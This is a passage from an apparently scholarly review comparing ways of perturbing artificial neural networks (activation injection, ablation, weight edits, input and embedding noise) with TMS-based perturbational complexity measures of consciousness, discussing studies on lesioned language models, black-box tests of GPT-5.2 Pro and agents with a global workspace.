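Roll and colleagues chose not to enlarge the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones, although programmers do this when they use dropout in training. Enlarging them would have kept the average output the same, but it would also have strengthened the undamaged connections, which a lesion does not do. They also acknowledge that zeroing can create states unlike any that occurred in training, and they treat their experiments as a stress test rather than a description of what each part normally does.

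Larger models were harder to damage. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing a component from a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and clear effects appeared only when the researchers damaged several layers at once. Later layers may have compensated, as they do when researchers ablate activations. A weight change may therefore cause a large response inside a large model without visibly affecting its answers.

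Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared two ways of damaging selected parts of OLMoE and of OLMo, a similar model without experts. They either set a part's output to zero or overwrote its weights with random values. They argue that using both methods better reflects what clinicians see, because damaged brain tissue can remain active while functioning badly. In terms of $Dx$, overwriting the weights subtracts the part's original contribution and adds an arbitrary new function of the same input.

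They chose which parts to damage by fine-tuning the models on speech from people with two types of aphasia and finding the weights most involved in learning each type. Damaging these parts led to more systematic declines on a clinical language test than damaging random parts of the same size. Choosing parts this way makes sense for imitating a particular disorder, but it would be a drawback in an artificial pulse, because the experimenter would have chosen the site for what it does.

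### Lasting changes and one-step edits

Weight changes imitate strokes well and magnetic pulses poorly for the same two reasons. A weight change lasts by default, and it has an effect only when a signal would pass through that weight, as with a connection lost to a stroke. Wang and colleagues say their edits aim to imitate focal, lasting damage, a description that does not fit a magnetic pulse.

The same is true of lasting changes in synapses, whether from learning or repeated stimulation. A small change in weights would be a reasonable model of the lasting aftereffects of some repetitive TMS protocols, but not of recovery from a stroke, which involves further changes. Yang and colleagues followed 68 patients over at least four sessions and found no significant link between how much a patient improved and how the best-matching noise level changed.

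Weight changes can also be useful alongside a pulse, as when Momi and colleagues cut connections in their brain model. Someone studying a language model could inject the same vector before and after damaging a layer, to see how the damage changed the model's response.

The remaining case is a weight change that an experimenter makes and undoes within a single step. In the two-unit network, raising the connection for one step has the same effect as injecting 0.4 into unit 2. The same holds for a transformer, but the number of positions affected depends on the forward pass. A pass that generates a new token usually processes only one token, so altering the weights for that pass affects one position. The pass that processes the prompt handles all its tokens together, so altering the weights there would affect every position. To make a local edit during that pass, the experimenter would have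 to use the altered weights at one token and the original weights at the rest.

Such an edit is local, transient and direct, and within that one run no downstream measurement could distinguish it from an injection of $Dx$. It differs from an ordinary injection only over repeated trials, because the experimenter fixes $D$ but the push depends on the network's state. In the two-unit network, the push is 0, 0.4 or 0.8 once the units have settled under an input of 0, 1 or 2, whereas a TMS operator delivers the same field each time. The push also grows with the network's activity, but the macaque neurons that Romero and colleagues recorded reached a lower peak when the pulse arrived during a busy period.

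In a transformer, normalisation removes much of the variation in the size of $Dx$, at least for weight matrices that read from the residual stream, but the direction of $Dx$ still varies. If an experimenter adds the same random matrix $D$ to the weights on every trial, and the incoming vectors $x$ on two trials are 60 degrees apart, the two values of $Dx$ will also be roughly 60 degrees apart. Averaging over trials would then cancel part of the response, whereas adding a fixed vector to the activations gives the same perturbation on every trial.

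A weight edit that is undone after one step is therefore best classed as an injection whose vector depends on the network's state. Calling it a weight perturbation is useful only when studying the connections themselves, such as how much the network relies on them at a given moment. Zeroing a group of weights for one step measures that reliance quite directly, because the injected vector $Dx$ is then the negative of what those connections were contributing. For an artificial pulse, the experimenter can inject a fixed vector, which avoids the dependence on the network's state.

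## Perturbing the input

Anyone who can send a model a prompt can change a word in it and compare the answers, whereas editing activations or weights requires access to the inside of the network. Clinicians can similarly play a sound, flash a light or touch a patient's skin and record the brain's response with EEG, without using a magnetic coil.

### Why clinicians use a coil

A sound reaches the cortex only if the ear, the auditory nerve and several relays deep in the brain all work. An injury can damage any of them, so a conscious patient may show no response. In *Probing the Brain's Capacity for Consciousness Through the Spatiotemporal Complexity*, Girardi Casali describes an advantage of TMS: the pulse bypasses both the sensory pathways and these deeper structures. A sound also mainly engages the areas its pathways lead to. For example, sounds preferentially activate a network that automatically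 redirects attention, according to *Auditory Stimulation-Evoked Frontoparietal Theta Asymmetry for Subtype Classification and Long-Term Prognosis Prediction*.

A theoretical reason also comes from *A perturbational approach for evaluating the brain's capacity for consciousness* (2009), which sets out the idea that consciousness depends on how well different areas of the cortex and thalamus influence one another, not on their access to sensory input. Dreaming fits this idea, because dreamers have experiences while largely cut off from their senses.

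Ragazzoni, Pirulli and colleagues (2013), in *Vegetative versus Minimally Conscious States*, compared magnetic and sensory stimulation in the same 13 patients. They applied 200 magnetic pulses to the motor cortex and subtracted the response to 200 sham pulses, given with a piece of plywood between coil and scalp. They also stimulated a nerve at each wrist with small electric shocks and played tones, one in five at a higher pitch.

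| Response | Vegetative state | Minimally conscious |
|---|---|---|
| TMS: both hemispheres | 0 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| TMS: stimulated hemisphere only | 3 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrist: normal first response in the cortex, on the better side | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Tones: early response | 7 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Rare tones: later response linked to attention | 0 of 8 | 0 of 5 |

A response to TMS in both hemispheres distinguished minimally conscious from vegetative patients in 12 of the 13 cases. Neither the shocks nor the tones distinguished the two groups. In one minimally conscious patient, shocks to the wrists produced no response in the cortex on either side, yet TMS activated both hemispheres. Nearly all the vegetative patients had an early response to the tones.

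Thirteen patients is a small sample, but Ragazzoni and colleagues cite an earlier study of 17 patients in which TMS gave much the same pattern. Casali and colleagues warn that PCI may be inaccurate if the pulse lands on damaged cortex, though the operator can usually deal with that by moving the coil.

### Complexity scores from sounds and heat

Ragazzoni and colleagues measured the size and location of the responses, but not their complexity. Sensory stimulation might do better if the responses to it were scored for complexity, and it is sometimes the only practical choice. *Not with a "zap" but with a "beep"* (2023) proposes a version of PCI for newborns and fetuses that would use sounds, flashes or smells.

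In *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli*, Górska, Rupp and colleagues (2020) used sound as the perturbation. They played rain or bubbling water, changed the character of the sound at an unpredictable moment, and calculated PCI from the EEG response to the change. Awake volunteers had a clear average response over the parietal cortex. This response vanished in deep sleep and was not significant in either group of patients, so it could not have identified the minimally conscious patients on its own. PCI, however, separated people presumed conscious from those presumed unconscious, even individually.

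This is encouraging, with two reservations. The researchers admitted only patients whose inner ears passed a hearing test, but that test does not check the auditory nerve or the brain. Oxygen deprivation caused the injury in 9 of the 12 unresponsive patients but only 2 of the 12 others, so the score may partly reflect the type of damage. The comparison between waking and sleeping volunteers does not have this second problem. *Assess the level of consciousness in patients with disorders of consciousness* likewise reports more complex EEG after sounds in minimally conscious patients than in unresponsive ones. But its measure showed the same trend at rest, so it is hard to say how much the sound contributed.

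The score also depends on the stimulus, which is a more basic difficulty. In *Sensory-evoked perturbational complexity in human EEG*, Montemagno, Courtin and colleagues (2025) calculated a variant of PCI from responses to heat and cold on the skin. It was lowest at 42 °C and higher at 10 °C and 60 °C. Menthol or capsaicin on the skin reduced it for cold stimuli, and it also changed with the probability of a hot or cold stimulus. None of this should alter how conscious someone is. Casali and colleagues, by contrast, found that the strength of the magnetic pulse had no significant effect on PCI in awake volunteers. The two studies calculated the index differently, so the comparison is loose, but a cutoff for sensory PCI would probably apply only to the exact stimulus used to set it.

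### Changing words and pixels

For an artificial network, the equivalent of a sound or flash is a changed token, pixel or prompt. Changing the input works even on closed models, whose owners let outsiders send inputs but not see activations. It requires no choice of layer or unit, so an experimenter can treat networks with very different designs in the same way. It also tends to keep the network in ordinary states. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point in favour of activation patching between two natural prompts, which usually pushes a model less far off-distribution than ablation does.

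The drawback of perturbing the input is that the experimenter cannot set the size or direction of the resulting change inside the model by choosing a word. Changing a word alters one token at the bottom of the grid. By layer 20, the difference has passed through 19 layers and spread to later tokens, and its size and direction depend on everything those layers did.

A weak response to a changed input is ambiguous, like a missing EEG response to sound in a patient who may be deaf. The later layers may barely react to disturbances, or the early layers may have removed the difference before it reached them. Many networks learn to remove small differences, such as a slight change in brightness, because these differences don't change what a photograph shows. In a language model that accepts images, a changed pixel must also pass through a separate image-processing network first. An experimenter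 with access to the activations can find the layer where the difference disappears, but nobody outside the company can do this with a closed model.

The content of the change also determines which parts of the network respond. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre affects the parts that identify the landmark and recall its location. Translating the prompt into Italian affects the parts that represent the language, and may not affect recall of the fact. Both are small changes to the same prompt, and neither gives a general measure of how the network responds to disturbance.

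Text also raises two practical problems. An experimenter cannot change a token by half, so there is no proper dose–response curve. If the new word has more tokens than the old one, every later token shifts position, so subtracting one run from the other no longer compares corresponding tokens. Pixels avoid both problems because an experimenter can brighten one by any amount without moving the others.

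An experimenter can perturb a closed model's input but can record only the output text and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens. PCI needs a table with a row for each part of the system, and the output alone leaves most of those rows empty.

### Four black-box tests of GPT-5.2 Pro

In *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) propose combining four kinds of evidence: behaviour, internal mechanisms, perturbation tests, and checks on how human observers form their impressions. In February 2026 they tried the behavioural and perturbation tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Neither requires internal access or human raters.

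They first asked the model three questions, on its description of itself, on repairing a contradiction and on continuity, each in five wordings. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 for being specific, admitting uncertainty and being coherent. The final score for a question is

$$r = m - 0.7\sqrt{v},$$

where $m$ is the mean over the five wordings and $v$ the variance, so inconsistent answers lower it. For the first question, $m$ was 0.867 and $v$ was 0.019, which gives 0.769. The overall score was 0.803. Then came the perturbations:

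| What they changed | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, which sets how randomly the software picks words | Answers vary more, but the score stays within 0.15 | Failed, inverted |
| Length of the text the model could read | Answers become less specific but stay coherent | Failed |
| Framing that played the model's inner life down or up | Self-description resists the framing | Failed, inverted |
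| An instruction that conflicted with its earlier self-description | Model resists the instruction | Failed, inverted |

"Inverted" means that the result clearly contradicted the prediction, for instance because the self-description followed the framing. No prediction passed, which Hughes and Nguyen take as a sign that the good behavioural scores were fragile. They decline to give a probability that the model is conscious because they had not run the checks on observers.

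That reading is sensible, but the results support little beyond it. GPT-5.2 Pro itself was the judge, which Hughes and Nguyen acknowledge as a limitation, and they report each test as pass or fail, without showing how far the score moved. One control did pass, in which asking the model to play a fully conscious being changed its score by only 0.011. But the scoring rewards specific, coherent answers, which a model can give in character, so the control is weak evidence about whether the model's claims changed.

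None of the four perturbations resembles a magnetic pulse. The software applies temperature after the forward pass, when it converts the model's score $z_i$ for each possible token into a probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. If the only two possible tokens score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and a 62% chance at 2. Changing the temperature affects the network's later activations only if the software picks a different token. Shortening the text removes part of the input for the whole run, and the other two perturbations add sentences about the thing under investigation.

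Tests like these can show that a model's statements about itself depend on how someone asks, which is a good reason to give those statements little weight, but they can't show how the network's parts affect one another. A person who agrees to deny being conscious would fail the last test, but there is no reason to think their PCI would fall. A company could also train a model to give steady answers and pass all four tests.

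### Noise on token embeddings

Adding noise to a token's embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer, is the borderline case mentioned earlier. Its best-known use is causal tracing, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as a variant of denoising (patching clean activations into a corrupted run). Both runs use the same prompt, but the corrupted run adds enough Gaussian noise to the embeddings that the model no longer gives the answer, so no second prompt is needed.

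Mathematically, adding the noise is an injection at the bottom of the residual stream. Like a random vector injected higher up, the noise is useful because the experimenter can set its strength and it carries no chosen message. But as with a changed word, each layer can alter or remove the disturbance before it reaches later layers.

The early layers may remove much of the added noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the method has fallen out of use partly because the noise is sometimes ineffective. They cite Zhang and Nanda's finding that the model can still give the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than in the original work. This looks like the activation plateaus described earlier, though it could have other causes. Either way, an experiment at a single noise level could be badly misleading.

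Embedding noise also lacks the main advantages of changing the input. It requires access to the model's internals, and the noisy vector generally matches no token in the vocabulary, so the network starts from a state that no text could produce. Its only remaining advantage is that the experimenter doesn't have to choose a layer.

### Images that steer the visual cortex

A sensory stimulus can be far more precise than a sound or flash if someone designs it with a good model of the pathway. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used altered photographs to push activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques in directions they had chosen beforehand. Each experiment took two days:

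1. On the first day, they showed a monkey more than 10,000 images and recorded typically ten sites, each picking up several neurons.
2. Overnight, they fitted an artificial vision network to those responses. They then used it to calculate small pixel changes for new images, which should move the recorded activity in the chosen direction and disturb it as little as possible in others.
3. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and altered images in random order, usually 40 times each.

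In one experiment with seven sites, researchers tried to excite one site without affecting the other six. The table gives the results for three targets in spikes per second, and the average increase in units of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of a site's responses to ordinary images. A site's normal range is about $4\sigma$.

| Target | Range for original images | Average for altered images | Increase |
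|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 54–294 | 514 | $5.4\sigma$ |
| Site 2 | 78–223 | 252 | $3.8\sigma$ |
| Site 3 | 27–164 | 152 | $3.5\sigma$ |

The other sites changed little on average. By eye, the altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals.

Most of the experiments targeted combinations of sites. In these, the average movement in the intended direction was $2.7\sigma$. This was 2.6 times the off-target effect for single images and 4.9 times when the researchers averaged over images, because the side effects differed from one image to the next and partly cancelled. The targeting was less precise than these ratios suggest, because the off-target figure is an average per direction and ten sites give nine directions at right angles to the target. An off-target effect of about $1\sigma$ in each adds up to $\sqrt{9} \times 1 = 3\sigma$, slightly more than the intended movement. On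 a typical single image, the activity therefore moved in a direction roughly 50 degrees from the chosen one, or about 30 degrees after averaging.

A magnetic coil cannot single out one recording site, and it always excites the surface more than what lies below. According to Ziemann and colleagues, a focal coil's field typically falls to half its surface strength at a depth of 1.2 to 1.4 centimetres and covers 8 to 12 square centimetres.

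Still, the altered images are a poor model for a pulse. They reach the inferior temporal cortex only by changing activity in the retina and the visual areas in between, so their effect is at most local among the sites that Gaziv and colleagues recorded, which sample a region of some 10 million neurons. The researchers also choose the content of the perturbation entirely. Unlike a magnetic pulse or an injected vector, the perturbation has to be recalculated for every image. When the researchers looked for one fixed pattern of pixels that would work on any photograph, their model predicted no net effect.

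Researchers can edit an open network's activations directly, so they don't need to perturb its input. The method is more appealing for closed models. A researcher could design inputs on an open model and send them to a closed one, much as Gaziv and colleagues designed images on an artificial network and showed them to a monkey. But the transfer reduces precision. When they replaced the monkey with simulated sites taken from their own vision network, the ratio of intended to unintended effects was still five times worse than predicted, simply because the fit was imperfect. They could also measure the images' effects with electrodes in the monkey's brain, and a closed model offers no equivalent.

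## How the choice of perturbation affects a complexity score

Clinicians take a high PCI to mean that many regions of the cortex affect one another and respond in different ways. This inference relies on four premises:

1. The response comes from interactions among the system's own parts.
2. The perturbation leaves those interactions intact.
3. The perturbation did not supply the complexity itself.
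4. The response can be compared with what the system would have done without the perturbation.

A TMS pulse roughly satisfies all four premises because it is local, brief and simple, and averaging over many pulses substitutes for the unperturbed comparison. Edits to artificial networks vary widely in how well they satisfy them.

A score also depends on which units the experimenter records, for how long, and how large a change has to be to count as a 1. A fair comparison of perturbations keeps all three fixed. It should also match the perturbations for size, because a larger perturbation pushes more entries over the threshold.

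### Five perturbations of a three-node network

Virmani and Nagaraj (2016), in *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information*, proposed a score for small networks that draws on both PCI and integrated information theory (IIT). In one of their examples, three nodes each hold a 0 or a 1 and calculate their next value from the other two. Node A becomes 1 if at least one of the others is 1 (an OR gate), node B if both are (AND), and node C if exactly one is (XOR). The procedure is as follows:

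1. Force one node to follow a random series of 200 zeros and ones, whatever its inputs, and record the other nodes.
2. Go back to the same starting state, hold the node at a constant value for 200 steps, and record again.
3. Calculate the complexity of each recorded series, and subtract the result for the constant input from the result for the random input.
4. Add up these differences over the recorded nodes.
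5. Repeat for every node and keep the largest total.

They measured complexity with Lempel–Ziv and with Effort-To-Compress, which repeatedly replaces the most common pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol until all the symbols are the same. The string 11010010 takes five of a possible seven replacements, so it scores 0.71.

The constant input is a clamp, and the random input is a clamp whose value changes at every step, so the score directly compares noise with clamping. When A started at 1 and the others at 0, random input to A gave B a complexity of 0.256 and C a complexity of 0.322. Holding A at 1 gave each of them 0.015. The differences add up to 0.548, more than the total for perturbing either B or C.

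The network is small enough to work out other perturbations of A by hand. In the table below, the starting state, the recorded nodes, the number of steps and the scoring method stay the same.

| Perturbation of node A | What B and C do afterwards | Combined complexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | B stays at 0, C alternates between 0 and 1 | 0.005 |
| Flip its value once | Both stay at 0 | 0 |
| Clamp it at 0 (zero ablation) | Both stay at 0 | 0 |
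| Clamp it at 1 | Both repeat a cycle of four steps | 0.030 |
| Change its rule from OR to XOR | Same as with no perturbation | 0.005 |
| Force it to follow a random series | Both vary irregularly | 0.578 |

The random series produces a score 19 times as high as the best of the others in the same network. Most of that complexity comes from the input. If B and C only copied A, the total would be about 0.6, because a random series of this length scores about 0.3 and a constant one scores 0. That is as high as the total for any three-node network that Virmani and Nagaraj tested. Scoring each node separately and adding the results counts the copied complexity twice. PCI would largely avoid this problem because it compresses the rows together in one table, and identical rows compress well.

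Forcing A to follow a series also cuts the loops that run through it, because A no longer responds to its inputs. A's own gate then has no effect, so replacing its OR with an AND would not change the scores for B and C.

Virmani and Nagaraj support their measure by comparing it with Φ, the quantity that IIT identifies with the amount of consciousness. Among the three-node networks, the one with three XOR gates scored highest on both measures, and those with three ANDs or three ORs scored lowest. This agreement may have more to do with the gates than with integration. An XOR gate passes on every change in one input if the other stays the same, whereas a network of three ANDs permanently stops responding soon after the first 0 in the random series. The agreement was weaker in larger networks. A five-node network with four ANDs and one XOR ranked second of 21 by average Φ but 17th by their measure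 with Effort-To-Compress.

They criticise PCI for using a single kind of perturbation, usually at one site, and note that nobody knows whether the activity a TMS pulse induces is random. Trying every node is an improvement where it is practical. But the pulse doesn't need to be random, and a simple perturbation is better for a complexity score because it contains less for the recorded units to copy.

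A lasting, regular input can also affect the score. Nikiforou, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *An Investigation of the Dynamical Transitions in Harmonically Driven Random Networks*, drove recurrent networks with oscillating stimuli and estimated the complexity of the response from its number of dimensions. The estimated complexity was highest when the ratio between the network's timescale and the stimulus's was intermediate. Changing only the speed of a lasting stimulus could therefore change a network's score.

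The other rows of the table show two further problems. Changing A's rule has no effect because OR and XOR differ only when B and C are both 1, which never happens in this cycle. Flipping A once stops C from alternating, yet it gives a lower score than leaving the network alone. The response to the flip is silence, which can be detected only by comparison with the unperturbed run.

### Do the parts really interact?

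Units can respond in different ways without affecting one another. Suppose 100 units receive the same input through different weights and have no connections among themselves. Changing a word of the input changes each unit by a different amount, so the table looks varied and the score may be high. Injecting a perturbation into all 100 units at once may also produce a high score without any interaction between them. If the experimenter perturbs only a few units and leaves them out of the table, the rest can respond only through connections between units.

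In a transformer, the residual stream carries an injected vector to every later layer, so these layers could each react to the vector separately rather than to one another's output. The experimenter can test this by holding one layer's output at its unperturbed values during the injection. If the responses of the later layers do not change, they did not depend on that layer.

Weight changes are the worst choice if the aim is to leave the interactions between units intact, because they change those interactions. In *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics*, Du and Huang (2025) fitted a recurrent network of 128 units to recordings from 128 electrodes on a monkey's cortex. The fitted network produced irregular, high-dimensional activity, but the activity settled to a fixed point when they deleted every connection with a strength above 1. A complexity score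 for the response to that edit would describe the damaged network rather than the original.

Milder edits can also change how a network behaves overall. Recurrent networks with random connections become chaotic when the variance of the connection strengths exceeds a critical value. *Transition to chaos separates learning regimes and relates to measure of consciousness* (Mastrovito, Liu and colleagues, 2024) connects this transition to a measure of consciousness. Jittering every weight with standard deviation $\sigma$ raises the variance, multiplying the average squared weight by $1 + \sigma^2$, which is 2.2 at the lowest noise level in the aphasia experiments. The jitter could therefore change the score just by pushing an orderly network into chaos.

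Clamps and ablations leave the weights unchanged, but they stop the affected units from responding to their inputs for as long as they last. A TMS pulse also silences the stimulated patch for a while, but other neurons can shorten or end that silence, whereas the rest of the network cannot end a clamp or ablation. This difference no longer matters if the clamp or ablation lasts for only one step.

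### How much complexity does the perturbation bring with it?

Noise that changes at every step can give a system a nearly perfect score even if its units don't interact. If an experimenter adds new random numbers to 1,000 unconnected units at every step, each entry in the table is effectively a coin toss, so the score is close to 1.

The same objection applies less to a single injection of a random vector, because the vector's random numbers can account for only a small part of the table. Suppose the residual stream carries the vector through 40 layers and no layer reacts. Each of the 1,000 rows then stays the same across all layers, so the table's 40,000 entries contain only 1,000 independent coin tosses. An ideal compression algorithm would give it a score of about 1/40. Recording only what each layer adds to the stream would remove even this randomness from the table.

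The experimenter can also test directly whether the score depends on the vector's complexity by replacing the random vector with a simpler one of the same length, such as one with only two values arranged in long blocks. If the score falls, it partly measures the vector. In people, the comparable evidence is that the pulse's site and strength had no significant effect on PCI.

Ablations and input changes are harder to check this way because the experimenter cannot simplify the pattern they introduce without changing its size.

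### What counts as the unperturbed run

An artificial network can provide an exact unperturbed run for any of these operations, but researchers do not always use that run in the same way. In *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, Breyton, Fousek and colleagues simulated a brain with 84 regions and added a brief current to one region at a time. They repeated each simulation with the same random noise but no current.

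They then divided the complexity of the perturbed activity by the complexity of the unperturbed activity. PCI instead measures the complexity of the evoked response. The two measures can disagree. If a pulse delays a burst of activity by a second, the perturbed and unperturbed runs differ in many places but may be equally hard to compress, which gives a ratio of 1. Subtracting one run from the other would show a large response.

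The ratio was highest, at about five, when the connections between regions were of intermediate strength. Sampling may explain part of that peak. Breyton and colleagues kept the highest ratio they found at each setting, and they ran 140 trials per stimulated region near the peak but only 6 elsewhere, so they had more chances of finding an extreme value near the peak. They also acknowledge as a major limitation that they recorded for ten seconds after the pulse, far longer than the few hundred milliseconds in human PCI.

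The table sets out how the operations fare on all four premises:

| Operation | Response comes from interactions | Interactions stay intact | Perturbation adds little complexity | Unperturbed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injecting a fixed vector once | Yes, outside the perturbed site | Yes, if the vector is small | Yes | Exact |
| Injecting fresh noise at every step | Partly: units may only pass on the noise | Yes, if the noise is weak | No | Exact |
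| Clamping at a constant value | Yes, outside the clamped units | No, while the clamp lasts | Yes | Exact |
| Ablation | Yes, outside the ablated part | No, while the ablation lasts | Depends on the activity it removes | Exact |
| Weight change | Only where signals pass through the changed weights | No | Depends on the activity passing through | Exact, but with a different system |
| Input change | Partly: units may respond separately | Yes | No: the new input has content | Exact if the two inputs line up |

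### A noise pulse in agents with and without a workspace

The most direct attempt to apply a PCI-style score to trained artificial agents is by Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*. The agents move around a small grid and see a patch of seven by seven squares. Phua trained them to imitate a program that already knew the right moves, with 20 random starts for each design:

- The feedforward agent has no memory and reacts only to what it sees.
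- The recurrent agent has a memory of 64 units.
- The workspace agent adds four slots of 16 numbers each. It writes information into the slots, and the part that chooses its actions reads all of them. The design follows global workspace theory.
- The self-model agent adds a module that summarises the workspace, the memory and the action the agent is about to take. The design follows higher-order theories, on which a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in it.

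To measure complexity, Phua injected a pulse of noise into the workspace, recorded the states that followed, converted them to ones and zeros, and compressed the result. If tighter integration led to higher complexity, the workspace agent should have scored highest. It scored lowest:

| Agent | Complexity (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
| Recurrent | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
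| Workspace | 0.33 ± 0.02 |

Phua offers three explanations, which could all be true at once. If many parts follow the same broadcast signal, they respond alike, and similar responses compress well. The workspace may also pull activity back to a few patterns useful for the task, so a disturbance dies away before it can branch out. Finally, the other agents' high scores may reflect failure, because a pulse that pushes an agent off course can produce irregular activity unrelated to integration. Phua concludes that raw complexity doesn't work as a proxy for integration across different designs, but does not treat the result as evidence against PCI in humans.

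The method calls for a pulse into the workspace, but the other two agents have no workspace, and Phua does not say where their pulses went. In a separate test of noise tolerance, an agent without a workspace received the noise in its recurrent memory, so the recurrent agent's pulse may have gone there too. The feedforward agent has no memory, so a pulse in its activations would be gone by the next step unless it changed the agent's move and therefore the agent's next observation.

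The agent least able to sustain a response had the highest score, most likely because the score included the agent's ordinary activity as it moved around the grid. Phua describes neither an unperturbed run nor averaging over repeated pulses, and at least one of these is needed to separate the evoked response from other activity.

The noise itself is less likely to have caused the high scores. If a pulse changed 64 numbers once in an episode of 32 steps, it would directly affect only about 3% of the entries. Noise at every step could directly affect every entry, but then the workspace agent should also have scored highly, unless its noise was much weaker.

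The recordings may explain more of the difference. Phua recorded the workspace, so the rows for agents without one must have come from somewhere else. Phua notes that the workspace rarely fills up during these short tasks. An empty slot contributes 16 rows that never change, which lowers the score regardless of the perturbation. So the result does not show that a workspace makes evoked responses simpler. A cleaner experiment would inject the same vector into the recurrent memory of both the recurrent and the workspace agents, record only that memory, and subtract an unperturbed run.

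Phua partly addresses irregular failures with a second score, which subtracts an agent's complexity on incorrect trials from its complexity on correct ones. This still compares perturbed trials with one another. A measure of how widely the workspace shares information explained about 15% of the variation in how much the agents' accuracy dropped in unfamiliar situations, and the second score added only about 2%.

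### What lesions and stronger noise did to the same agents

Phua's other experiments used ablation, and their results are much easier to interpret. In one task, an agent had to decide which of two faint cues it had seen and then bet on being right. When Phua replaced the self-model's output with zeros, accuracy hardly changed, going from 88.5% to 88.2%, but confidence no longer tracked accuracy. The agent had been more confident in a correct decision than in an incorrect one 92% of the time, and this fell to 50%, which is chance.

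Phua compares this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. The comparison is suggestive, but the wiring guaranteed most of the result. The part that chose the answer read the workspace directly, so the lesion could do it little harm. The part that set the confidence read only the self-model, so it received the same zeros on every trial and gave almost the same confidence each time, about 0.54.

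Another task required the agent to remember two cues and report them at different times. The workspace agent got both right in 99.5% of episodes with four slots, 28.1% with two and 0% with zero. Failure with zero slots was again inevitable by design, because the cues could reach the agent's decisions only through the workspace.

The noise-tolerance test is more informative about the complexity result. Phua added random noise to the slots after the agent had written to them and before it read them, then raised the noise until accuracy fell to 75%. The workspace agent reached that point with noise only 4% as large as the normal signal, and at 10% it was close to guessing. Training it with noise did not help. The self-model agent still got more than 80% of its decisions right with noise at 50%, even when Phua switched the self-model off, so the self-model's output cannot fully explain this tolerance.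 The advantage was less consistent in a follow-up with five random starts, where two of the five self-model agents fell to 75% accuracy at a noise level of about 17%.

The agent with the lowest complexity was therefore extremely easy to disrupt. A perturbation can have a large effect and still produce a low score, just as a strong pulse to a sleeping brain can evoke a large but simple response. The test also shows why the strength of a pulse matters. Phua does not report the strength used in the complexity experiment, so the workspace agent may have been working almost normally or guessing at random during the recording. Repeating the measurement at several strengths would settle this.

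### Measuring complexity without a perturbation

A measure that needs no perturbation would be convenient, since so much depends on the choice of one. Breyton and colleagues tested whether this is possible using EEG recordings from 15 volunteers, taken while they were awake and while they were under an anaesthetic. None responded under anaesthesia, but the five given ketamine reported dreams when they woke, while the ten given xenon or propofol reported nothing.

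The researchers calculated a quantity they call fluidity from the resting EEG, recorded without any pulses:

1. Divide the recording into short windows.
2. In each window, measure how closely every pair of electrodes varies together. This gives one pattern of connections per window.
3. Calculate how similar each window's pattern is to every other window's.
4. Take the variance of these similarities. It is high if the brain keeps leaving some patterns and returning to others.

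Fluidity perfectly separated recordings with reported experience from those without it, as PCI did in the same people. The plain Lempel–Ziv complexity of the resting EEG separated them less well. Under ketamine, two of five volunteers had more complex activity than when awake. The result for fluidity is promising, but the researchers tried four resting measures on only 15 people, so it needs repeating in a larger group.

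Du and Huang combined the two approaches by fitting a network to resting activity and then perturbing it. They added the same tiny amount to all 128 units and measured how far the average activity had moved 5 and 10 milliseconds later. It moved less in networks fitted to recordings from anaesthesia than in those fitted to wakefulness. The method needs no magnetic coil, but it measures the size of the response, not its complexity. The detailed results come from one monkey, and their reliability depends on how well the network fits the recordings.

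Resting measures work in people because the brain is always active. A recurrent artificial network can also stay active while its input is constant. A transformer computes nothing between inputs, so the nearest substitute for a resting state is its activity while it generates text.

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, recorded 128 activations from GPT-2 Medium as it generated 256 tokens. Their index combines how strongly activity at one token is related to activity many tokens later with how much the units drift in and out of step. They standardised it so that the average over all the trials was 0:

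| Condition | Index |
|---|---|
| Explaining or reasoning | 0.411 |
| Same prompts, noise added to some weights | 0.191 |
| Same prompts, some attention heads removed | 0.167 |
| Same prompts, words picked much more randomly | −0.194 |
| Repeating a word or phrase | −0.575 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, reasoning differed significantly only from the condition with more random words. A larger problem is that the index cannot distinguish the effects of the network from those of the text it reads. Ugail and Howard damaged the last four of the model's 24 layers but recorded from the first half. Later layers cannot affect earlier ones within a forward pass, so the damage could change the recordings only by changing which words the model wrote and then read back. They acknowledge that the damage could act this way. The low score for repetition has a similar explanation, since a model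 that keeps reading the same word receives very regular input.

A perturbation solves this problem if the perturbed and unperturbed runs use the same text. The response still depends on the text, so the experimenter has to repeat the measurement on many texts.
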